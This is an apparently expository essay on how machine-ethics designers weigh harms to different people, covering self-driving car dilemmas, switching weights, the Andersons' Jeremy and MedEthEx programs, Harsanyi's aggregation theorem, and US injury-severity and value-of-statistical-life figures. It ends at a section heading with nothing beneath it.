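# Weighing Harms to Different People in Machine Ethics: The Case of Self-Driving Cars

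## What has to be settled before harms can be added up

Machine ethics combines computer science and philosophy to study how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. One of its standing problems is how to weigh harms to different people. When each action open to a machine would put different people at risk, somebody has to decide how bad each injury is, how much each person counts, and whether moderate harms to several people can outweigh a grave harm to one. A human driver in an emergency mostly reacts, but a programmer has to answer these questions in advance, in numbers, for every machine that will run the program.

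Most of the worked examples involve self-driving cars, partly for physical reasons. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that a passenger car at 100 kilometers an hour needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded truck about eight, and nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do in that time, so some crashes will happen. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, explains that giving control back to a person at the last moment often doesn't help, because human reactions are too slow. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

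The problem also arises when no crash is imminent. A driver who crosses the center line to give a cyclist more room moves some of the cyclist's risk elsewhere. Goodall counts any such transfer as an ethical decision, whether or not the driver is aware of making it.

### From actions to a sum

An action is one of the options open to the machine at a given moment, such as braking, swerving or holding course. An outcome is what follows if the machine takes that action and the world turns out a certain way. A single action can therefore have several possible outcomes, depending, for example, on whether a pedestrian at the curb steps out. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets this out in the standard form of decision theory. An action assigns an outcome to each possible world, one of which is the actual world. A utility function gives each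 outcome a number for its moral value, and a credence function gives each world a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the actual one. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all the worlds, of the value of its outcome in each world multiplied by the credence in that world. The best-known rule, expected utility maximization, selects the action with the highest total.

Engineers usually count harm instead of value, so that the lowest total wins. Harm here means damage to a person's body or welfare, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst). Expected harm is the probability that a harm occurs multiplied by its size; many engineers simply call this risk, and *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) defines the word in just that way. Aggregation means combining the harms to several people into one verdict on an action.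 Adding them is the commonest method, though there are others. A weight is a number that says how much something counts in the combination. Put together, these give the cost C of an action a:

C(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a)

The index i runs over everyone the choice could affect. For each person, pᵢ(a) is the probability of harm if the machine takes action a, hᵢ(a) is the size of that harm, and wᵢ is the person's weight. If someone might suffer injuries of several sizes, the single product becomes a sum over those injuries.

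Every symbol in the formula stands for a decision somebody has to make. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 ethical machines and lists the main difficulties for designs of this kind. It is hard to decide which consequences to include and how far into the future to follow them. It is also hard to choose the unit. A designer might count survivors or use quality-adjusted life years (years of life, marked down for poor health), and the choice can change the answer. Even when every consequence has a number, adding the numbers may be wrong. This last difficulty differs from the others because better data would not remove it. The formula treats a harm of 0.3 to each of two people as exactly as bad as a harm of 0.6 to one person, which is a moral claim that arithmetic does not support.

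### Two pedestrians and a passenger

Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop in time and must either go straight, which endangers two pedestrians, or swerve, which endangers its one passenger. Neither option endangers anyone else.

| Action | Person | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Pedestrian A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Go straight | Pedestrian B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
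| Swerve | Passenger | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

With a weight of 1 for everybody, going straight costs 0.60 and swerving costs 0.50. The car should swerve.

This result depends on adding the pedestrians' losses together. Each pedestrian stands to lose less than the passenger, 0.30 against 0.50, so a rule such as maximin, which ranks options only by how the worst-off person fares, can give the opposite result. The sum also leaves out how the two pedestrians' risks are correlated. The total is 0.60 if the car has an even chance of hitting both pedestrians or neither, and also if it is certain to hit exactly one of them, although many people would see those as quite different risks.

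If the passenger's weight is w and the pedestrians' weight stays at 1, the weighted harm is 0.50 × w for swerving and still 0.60 for going straight. The two are equal when w = 1.2, so the car swerves below that weight and goes straight above it. A weight at which the preferred action changes is called a switching weight. The idea comes from public cost-benefit analysis, where officials ask how far an estimate would have to move before they preferred a different project. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, part of the British government's manual for comparing policy options, has a chapter on switching values. Designing Buildings' *Switching values*, an entry in a construction-industry wiki, quotes a Treasury definition of a switching value as the point at which "the choice of the preferred option would switch to another ...".

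A designer who knows the switching weight can tell which disagreements matter. If a manufacturer favors its customers slightly, with a weight of 1.1, the decision in this case stays the same. A weight of 1.3 reverses it, and a weight of 3 has the same effect as 1.3. The switching weight varies from case to case, however. With a third pedestrian in the same danger, the harm from going straight would be 0.90, and the passenger's weight would have to exceed 1.8 to change the decision.

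The other inputs have switching values too. At equal weights, the two actions tie if the pedestrians' injuries rate 0.5 instead of 0.6, or if the passenger's chance of injury is 60% instead of 50%. Crash predictions can easily be off by that much. In close cases, an error in the injury model can affect the choice as much as an openly declared preference for the passenger, and it is much harder to spot.

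### Why a score means nothing alone

Multiplying all three weights by ten raises the total for going straight to 6.0 and the total for swerving to 5.0, and the car still swerves. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so it was enough to vary the passenger's and leave the pedestrians' at 1. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the choice either. If hard braking will give the passenger a sore neck worth 0.05 whatever the car does next, the original totals rise to 0.65 and 0.55, and the gap is still 0.10.

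The choice therefore depends on the relative action value, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the alternatives. Swerving, at 0.50, is better than an alternative at 0.60, but it would be much worse than braking in the lane if the car could do that and it scored 0.20. Goodall describes an early military model, funded by the US Army and called the Metric of Evil, that compares two battlefield actions by adding up the evil of each one's consequences. The calculation includes high and low estimates, confidence intervals and whether the harm was intended. To find the weights, a panel of experts rated a set of test cases, and the developers adjusted the weight of each type of consequence until the output matched the ratings. Weights obtained this way reproduce the panel's judgments without explaining them, and Goodall notes that the model gives its user no evidence for its conclusions.

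The harm weights can be rescaled freely only if the same constant multiplies everything in the sum, and in a working car the sum usually contains more than harm. A planner that also counts travel time will drive more cautiously if its designers multiply the harm weights by ten and leave the weight on time unchanged. Fixed limits cause a similar problem. The method in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* compares a path's cost with the highest acceptable cost in the circumstances, and takes no further action if the path's cost is within that limit. If every weight doubles and the limit doesn't change, some paths that used to pass will fail.

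### What a weight can attach to

Four different things can carry a weight, and published work does not always keep them apart.

Some weights represent how much worse one kind of injury is than another, no matter who suffers it. A broken leg weighs more than a bruise, and a death more than a broken leg. For example, *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) uses weighted cost functions over levels of injury severity, and a utilitarian algorithm that steers the car onto the path that scores lowest on them.

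Other weights apply to people. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such weights in ordinary traffic by running a simulated car through 683 scenes of merging, turning and highway driving. An egoistic setting counted only the risk to the car itself, an altruistic setting counted only the risk to other road users, and a collective setting took the average of the two. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while under the other two settings the car stopped and let that vehicle pass. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car. The exact percentages should be treated with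 some caution, because the other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well those vehicles could predict its movements. Still, the weights clearly changed who bore the risk, even though none of the scenes involved a choice of victims.

A designer can also weight ethical principles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that scores each possible path on total risk, protection of the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a cap on personal risk, and then weights these scores according to regional guidelines. A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can instead weight each theory, for instance by how strongly they believe it is correct. This requires a common scale for the theories' verdicts. More generally, Tolmeijer and colleagues found that when machines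 combine theories, it is still unclear how to merge the results or what to do when they conflict.

Weights on injuries are easy to confuse with weights on persons because the two can produce identical numbers in a single case. In the two-option example, only the passenger faces a harm of 1.0. Raising the weight of that injury to 1.3 has the same effect as raising the passenger's own weight to 1.3, and the car goes straight. But suppose everyone, passenger and pedestrians alike, faces the same injury with a 50% chance. The expected harm is then 1.0 for going straight and 0.5 for swerving. An injury weight multiplies both figures, so it cannot change the decision, however large it is. A weight on the passenger changes the decision once it passes 2. Evidence about pain, disability and survival bears on how bad an injury is, while a rule that one person's death counts for more than another's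 needs a moral argument.

### Whether such dilemmas matter for real cars

Cases like the two-option example come from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that began with the philosopher Philippa Foot. In her original case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless the driver steers it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Keeling defines a trolley case for cars as one in which the car must take one of two actions, the outcome of each is known, each distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither satisfies the interests of all of them. The two-option example relaxes the requirement that outcomes be known, since it contains probabilities.

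Several writers think trolley cases are a poor guide. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids gave three reasons in 2016, which Nyholm's 2018 overview repeats. Trolley cases admit only a handful of morally relevant facts. They set aside moral and legal responsibility, which is central after any real crash. They also assume that outcomes are known for certain, whereas people who program a car in advance don't know what situations it will meet and have to work with risks. Nyholm and Smids called reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Goodall has also urged a move from trolley problems to risk management, although he still finds the thought experiments useful for stress-testing a proposed rule. For example, in one of his own, a car that always minimizes expected damage has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and it hits the one wearing a helmet.

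Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, doubts that a car could be in a trolley case. As Keeling reports the argument, a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice could probably avoid the dilemma, and a car too fast to avoid it would probably lack the control to choose. In *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" and says the hard questions arise in mundane ones. Approaching a crosswalk with a limited view is a typical case. A human driver relies on intuition there, but *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) stresses that an automated car needs the trade-off written down, and in the same way for every vehicle.

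Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that trolley cases will never happen, but replies that an idealized case can still isolate one property of an action and show whether it makes a moral difference. The ideal gas law is similarly useful for describing real gases, although no gas is ideal. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd, or brake and let the skid run its course. Most people would presumably allow it to brake. If so, it matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it, as well as how much harm results. A sum of probabilities and injuries omits this difference unless someone explicitly includes it.

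Keeling handles risk with the decision model described above, in which credences represent uncertainty. Trolley cases bear on the utility function, that is, on what makes an outcome better or worse. A designer has to settle that whether or not the outcomes are certain, and there is no point in calculating expected utility until it is settled.

The reply depends on whether value and probability can be separated in this way. Someone might hold that exposing a person to danger is wrong even if nothing happens, or that a certain death is worse than a thousand one-in-a-thousand risks. They would not accept that a value fixed in a case without risk can simply be multiplied by a probability. Keeling has a partial answer, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to include how they came about. But the more of the risk a designer includes in the outcome, the less the designer can learn about its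 value from a case without risk.

Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes that the objections to these algorithms are decisive, because a real car does not know how many people are involved or what their chances of survival are, and engineers do not generally build driving software out of explicit rules of that sort. He still sees a more modest use for the cases, which is to help people work out what matters before engineers design anything. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reaches a fairly similar view, treating the comparison with trolley cases as one useful method among several.

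Hölzer (2025) continues the argument in *Enter Technico*, reviewing a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that defends the dilemmas. He objects that recommendations drawn from them ignore what the technology can do, and he would make braking, not evasive steering, the default in a crash. But he also warns that a system that minimizes the total number of crashes may shift danger from people inside cars to people outside them. Making braking the default does not settle whether that shift is acceptable. Risk management needs a scale of harm and a weight for each person, just as the dilemmas do, and a planner that adds up risks without stated weights in effect gives everyone a weight of 1.

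## An early machine-ethics program that added up pleasure and pain

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote one of the first programs to choose between actions by adding up their effects on people. Their project's website, Machine Ethics, dates it to 2004. The program is called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who in 1789 published a method for calculating the value of an action from the pleasure and pain it causes. It applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, taking everyone it affects equally into account. The general rule is:

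Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The program sums over every affected individual and selects the action with the highest total. Apart from the sign, this is the cost formula from the first section with every weight set to 1 and the size of a harm split into intensity and duration.

Bentham listed seven factors. A teaching page from Lander University sets out six of them as variables: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon the pleasure comes), fecundity (whether more pleasure is likely to follow) and purity (whether pain is likely to follow). The seventh is extent, the number of people affected. The Andersons' formula includes the first three and accounts for extent by summing over everyone affected. It omits fecundity and purity, but a user can account for them by entering later pleasures and pains separately. Omitting propinquity is more of a moral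 choice, since a pain next year then counts as much as a pain today.

The working program, Jeremy, is simpler still and leaves out duration. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The user names an action and a person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts these into numbers, from 2 for "very pleasurable" to −2 for "very displeasurable", and 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for the likelihood, then multiplies each pair and adds up the products.

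### Three people and some music

Suppose a robot in a care home can play music in the lounge or leave the room quiet, and three residents are sitting there.

| Action | Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | Ana | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Play music | Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Play music | Carl | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Keep quiet | Ana | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep quiet | Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
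| Keep quiet | Carl | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without duration, playing music scores 0.5 and keeping quiet scores 0.3, so the robot should play. But if Carl's headache lasts three hours and every other effect lasts one, the total for playing falls to −2.7. With the other effects still at one hour, any headache longer than about 68 minutes reverses the decision.

On the coarse scale, the passenger's injury of 1.0 in the two-option example becomes −2, and each pedestrian's injury of 0.6 is closest to −1. With a probability of 0.5 for everyone, going straight and swerving both score −1.0. Jeremy would present the two actions as equally correct, although the finer scale favored swerving.

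These totals rest on several assumptions. "Very pleasurable" must mean the same amount of pleasure for Ana as for Carl, and exactly twice as much as "somewhat pleasurable". Each resident must count equally. How the pleasure and pain are spread must not matter, because Ana's pleasure cancels an equal amount of Carl's pain in the total. A designer can refine the scale or adjust the weights, but adding at all still needs an argument. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the great utilitarians, including John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare, took adding for granted without arguing for it.

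### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk restate the theorem in terms of what is good for people, which fits the present question better. It concerns prospects, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three premises:

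- How good a prospect is for a given person follows expected utility theory. One can give each outcome a utility so that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility.
- How good a prospect is morally, for the whole group, follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Economists call this ex-ante Pareto.

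None of these involves adding one person's good to another's, but Harsanyi proved that moral value must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, uses a separate scale for each person, running from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Moral value also runs from 0, when both get their worst outcome, to 1, when both get their best. If Ann gets an outcome worth a on her scale and Bob gets one worth b on his, x is the moral value of that combination.

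In one coin toss, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, while tails leaves both with their worst. In a second, heads gives Ann a and leaves Bob with his worst, while tails gives Bob b and leaves Ann with hers. Each toss gives Ann an even chance of a and Bob an even chance of b, so the two are equally good for each person and, by the third premise, morally equal. By the second premise, a toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. The first is therefore worth half of x, and the second is worth half the value of "a for Ann alone" plus half the value of "b for Bob alone". Since the tosses are worth the same, x is the value of a for Ann alone plus the value of b for Bob alone.

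It remains to find those two values. On Ann's scale, getting a is exactly as good for her as a probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Bob gets his worst either way, so moral value follows Ann's. If w_A is the moral value of giving Ann her best while Bob gets his worst, then a for Ann alone is worth w_A × a. The same reasoning for Bob gives:

x = w_A × a + w_B × b

The proof also requires that every combination of individual outcomes be possible, a requirement Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. The comparison of the two tosses shows why the total in the two-option example does not depend on how the pedestrians' risks are correlated, because each pedestrian's own risk is the same either way. Someone who thinks the correlation matters has to reject a premise, most likely the third.

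### What the theorem leaves open

The premises don't fix the weights w_A and w_B, which also depend on where each person's scale begins and ends. If Ann's best outcome is a cup of tea and Bob's is forty more years of life, equal weights on those two scales would treat the tea as being as important as the years. Saying that Ann and Bob count equally therefore requires comparing what each stands to gain. Scholars disagree about whether the theorem already contains such comparisons. The philosopher John Broome held that it assumes them, and Richard Jeffrey held that they can be derived from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it does neither, which seems right because the proof above combines Ann's and Bob's utilities only after weighting each. Harsanyi held that anyone who accepts the premises must at least act as if they were making the comparisons.

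Even if well-being can be compared between people, giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Giving the passenger a weight of 1.3 violates this premise, because swapping the passenger's fate with a pedestrian's would change the total. But it violates none of Harsanyi's three premises, so a manufacturer could accept his theorem and still favor its customers, as long as it gave pedestrians a weight above zero.

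The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether the theorem adds up well-being. It adds up utilities, which reflect how good various gambles are for a person and need not be amounts of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has nothing, the sum is only about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities then gives priority to the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a formal reply to Sen. It starts from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk, based on a plain sum of utilities, and proves that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must judge by a weighted version of that sum. This ties the theorem more closely to utilitarianism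 but does not determine the weights.

Sen's point can reverse the decision in the two-option example. Suppose a sure harm of 0.5 is better for a person than an even chance of 0 or 1, and that squaring the harms captures this caution. The pedestrians' injuries now count as 0.36 each, while the passenger's still counts as 1.0. With everyone's weight at 1, the expected harm is 0.36 for going straight and 0.50 for swerving, so the car goes straight. Before adding up harms, a designer needs to know whether the injury scale already includes people's caution about risks to their health.

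### A coin toss between two people

Another economist, Peter Diamond, attacked the second premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). His objection can be applied to a car that is bound to hit one of two pedestrians, who would suffer the same injury and don't differ in any way that matters. Hitting either one counts as a harm of 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives each an expected harm of 0.5, which also adds up to 1. Adding up harms therefore gives no reason to prefer the toss, yet many people would prefer it because it gives both pedestrians a chance of escaping injury.

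The problem comes from expected utility theory's sure-thing principle, or independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either of them. Diamond accepted this for a person's own choices but not for society's.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, answered that the principle applies to social decisions as well. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the rationality postulates behind it "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. The usual reasoning is that only one side of the coin comes up, so if the car hits the pedestrian on the left, the injury is as bad as it would have been without a toss. A preference for tossing is also hard to follow consistently. Once the coin has landed on heads, the choice is again between hitting the left pedestrian for certain and tossing, so the same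 preference would call for another toss.

Diamond's supporters can reply that losing a fair toss differs from being singled out, and that the second toss would add no fairness. A designer could then count unfair treatment as a separate harm and include it in the total. But someone would have to assign a number to unfairness, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show how to choose it.

The disagreement matters mainly in near-ties, because in an exact tie even someone who wants only to minimize total harm can let the car toss a coin. If the left pedestrian faces an expected harm of 0.50 and the right one 0.51, minimizing total harm means hitting the left one, while a coin toss gives an expected harm of 0.505. Every car with the same program would make the same choice, so one kind of person could be hit in every close call, like the motorcyclist with the helmet in Goodall's thought experiment. Tossing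 a coin would avoid this but add 0.005 to the expected harm in each case. Harsanyi's argument shows that accepting the extra harm is inconsistent with expected utility theory, but a designer might reasonably accept it anyway.

### From one sum to several duties

The Andersons had other reasons for abandoning Jeremy. They thought a machine could follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person, since it can do the arithmetic strictly, stay impartial and consider every option. But they wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they concluded that this one fails the last requirement because it could permit killing one person to save five. Anderson and Anderson (2009) add in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that the theory can conflict with justice, because what people deserve depends on what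 they did in the past, while the sum includes only future consequences. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't answer this objection, because its third premise makes moral value depend entirely on how good prospects are for the people involved. That leaves no room for a right that protects someone even when breaking it would do more good.

They turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who in 1930 proposed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favors, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm, and improve oneself. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. He also held that avoiding harm is generally a stronger duty than doing good, but he offered only intuition for resolving conflicts. Anderson and Anderson describe someone who has promised to clean out their parents' gutters, then gets a call from a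 friend whose car has broken down and to whom they owe a favor. Ross's list includes all the relevant duties but provides no way to choose between them.

The Andersons' solution was to have a program learn from cases how to balance the duties. Their program, MedEthEx, deals with one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and says which action is correct. The scores available in this dilemma allow 18 possible cases, and the Andersons trained the program on four of them. For each duty, the table shows the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a negative number means that accepting scores higher.

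| Patient's refusal | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| Medicine for mild symptoms, because of a false rumor | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, in denial about having cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Surgery on a facial growth, out of depression | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

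Anderson and colleagues write that simple linear weights cannot express the relationships between the duties, and these four cases are enough to prove it for this scale. In the chemotherapy case, a lead of 2 on harm and 2 on doing good outweighs 2 points of autonomy. In a weighted sum, a lead of 4 and 4 would then outweigh 4 points of autonomy, and therefore also 3. But in the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy outweigh that lead, so no set of weights can give both answers.

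The Andersons therefore used inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that searches for logical conditions fitting all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It produced four conditions, any one of which makes an action preferable. For example, an action is preferable if it scores at least 3 higher than the alternative on autonomy, or if it scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm and no more than 2 lower on autonomy. Together, the conditions mean that the doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would mean any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before. They reused it in EthEl, a program that decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medication and when to report a refusal.

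The principle gave the right answer in all 14 remaining cases, but this test was easier than it sounds because twelve of the answers follow directly from the taught cases. For instance, if a fully autonomous refusal prevails when the patient's life is at stake, it also prevails when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. The program had to generalize beyond the taught cases in only two, where a less than autonomous refusal would lead to harm but no loss of benefit. The failure of linear weights depends partly on the scores, because the experts gave full autonomy almost absolute priority and the scale stopped at 2. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead, weights of 2 for preventing harm, 1 for doing good and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce the principle in all 18 cases.

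Within its one dilemma, MedEthEx solves the problem Ross left open and can give a reason for each answer, but it depends on experts who agree. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that intuitions can conflict, and propose to derive principles from the conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent. Anderson and Anderson argue that many moral questions people once disputed, such as slavery, now have settled answers, and that scoring the duties may at least reveal what a remaining dispute is about. They would keep machines out of areas where experts still disagree. That policy is workable for a medical adviser, which can pass a hard case to the doctor. A car at speed can't do this, so it would have to stay off roads where disputed cases might arise.

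MedEthEx also never has to weigh one person against another, because all three duties are owed to the same patient. Anderson and colleagues say they initially included the number of people affected in the score for each duty, along with intensity and duration. To use the method in the two-option example, an expert would have to decide whether moderate injuries to two pedestrians violate the duty to prevent harm as seriously as a grave injury to one passenger. Jeremy did that addition explicitly, but in the later design the expert has to do it before entering a score.

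## How injuries are put on one scale: the US transport department's values

Jeremy's users picked a level of pleasure or pain by feel. Hospitals and crash investigators rate injuries more carefully, often with the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) maintains. A coder looks up each injury by type and location in the body to find its severity, from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). According to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*, only certain injuries are coded 6. The patient's death alone doesn't make an injury a 6, and people also die of injuries coded 4 or 5.

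Most serious crashes leave a person with several injuries. The simplest summary is the Maximum AIS, or MAIS, which is the code of the person's worst single injury. In January 2013, as AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)* recounts, the European Commission and its road safety group agreed to define a serious road injury as MAIS 3 or higher, written MAIS3+. The Injury Severity Score (ISS) takes the highest code in each of the three worst-injured body regions, squares it and adds the squares:

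ISS = A² + B² + C²

Codes of 4, 3 and 2 therefore give 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. *A Comprehensive Model for Trauma Research Design* describes a patient with this score who has two injuries coded 4, a torn liver and a torn kidney. Both are in the abdomen, so the ISS counts only one. A newer version of the score, which counts the three worst injuries wherever they are, gives the same patient 41.

### Why the ranks don't add up

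The epidemiologist Susan Baker and colleagues devised the ISS in 1974 from the records of 2,128 people injured in car crashes in Baltimore. They rejected a plain sum because people with injuries of 4 and 3 did not die at the same rate as people with injuries of 5 and 2, although both pairs add up to 7. Adding the squares matched the death rates better, but Dehouche (2022), in *The injury severity score*, shows that patients with the same score can still die at different rates. Patients with a 4 and two 3s score 34, as do patients with a 5 and a 3, yet 43% of the first group died and 59% of the second. The paper also shows that the score can reorder patients for no medical reason. A patient with two 4s (32) ranks just below one with a 5 and two 2s (33), but if each patient's worst injury improves by one level, the scores become 25 and 24, and the order reverses.

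Dehouche traces these problems to the fact that the codes are ranks. A 4 is worse than a 3 and a 5 is worse than a 4, but the codes don't show whether the two steps are equally large. This matters even more when the injuries belong to different people. Suppose a car will injure either two people at level 3 or one person at level 5. Adding the codes gives 6 against 5, so by that method the car should spare the pair. Adding their squares gives 18 against 25, so by that method it should spare the single person. Both methods keep the levels in the right order, and the AIS provides only that order, so it can't settle which method is correct.

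### Injuries as fractions of a death

To add up the benefits of safety rules and compare them with the costs, the US Department of Transportation values each MAIS level as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, its dollar figure for preventing one death. The current figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The fractions have stayed the same since 2011, and FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the department's truck and bus safety agency, still uses them.

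| MAIS level | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21.3 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

The steps between injury levels are very uneven. Going from minor to moderate adds 0.044, while going from critical to unsurvivable adds 0.407. A designer who adds these values up accepts that 334 minor injuries, or ten serious ones, would outweigh a death, as the last column shows. Some philosophers deny that any number of minor injuries could outweigh a death, an objection that a later section takes up.

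In the two-option example, the pedestrians' injuries of 0.6 are close to critical, and the passenger's injury of 1.0 corresponds to a death. With the official fractions, the expected harm is 2 × 0.5 × 0.593 = 0.593 for going straight and 0.50 for swerving, so the car still swerves, and the passenger's switching weight is about 1.19. If the pedestrians' injuries are only severe, one level lower, the expected harm of going straight falls to 0.266 and the car goes straight. It would then swerve only if at least four pedestrians were in the same danger.

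An analyst applies only one fraction to each injured person, however many injuries that person has, because each fraction is already an average over everyone with that MAIS level. Someone who dies counts as 1, whatever the code of the injury. If a critical injury carries a 59% risk of death, as in the Baltimore group with a 5 and a 3, its expected harm is 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.593, or about 0.83. A car that used 0.593 for such an injury would considerably underestimate the harm.

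The original data are another source of error, because police officers classify crash injuries on a coarser, five-letter scale and FMCSA uses a statistical table to convert their reports to MAIS levels. FMCSA then adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs and other economic losses to the values based on the fractions, so the ratios between its full costs need not match the ratios between the fractions.

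### Where the dollar figure comes from

In the 1960s and 1970s, officials valued a life by the earnings a victim would lose. They now base the value on what people will give up for a little more safety. The US health department (HHS, 2021) gives the example of 10,000 people who would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, although nobody has put a price on any particular person's life.

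Most of the evidence comes from wages. Riskier jobs tend to pay more, and economists estimate how much of the difference compensates for the risk of death after allowing for other features of the job. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes how the department chose among 15 such studies for the estimate it still updates. Nine of them, with values from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million, averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department excluded two others, at about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high; including them would have raised the average to $12.7 million. Each year the department adjusts the 2012 figure for prices and real incomes, assuming that a 1% rise in income increases the value of safety by 1%.

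The dollar figure cancels out of a choice between injuries, but it matters once a planner also counts travel time. The Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) works through the example of a railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years. A bridge would prevent 0.7 deaths a year, worth $9.59 million at the 2024 value of $13.7 million per death. It would also spare 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait, worth about $403,000 a year at $21.80 an hour per person. At these rates, one death equals roughly 628,000 hours of travel. An extra hour in a car would therefore be worth it to reduce the risk of a death by 1 in 500,000, but not by 1 in a million.

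### One figure for everyone

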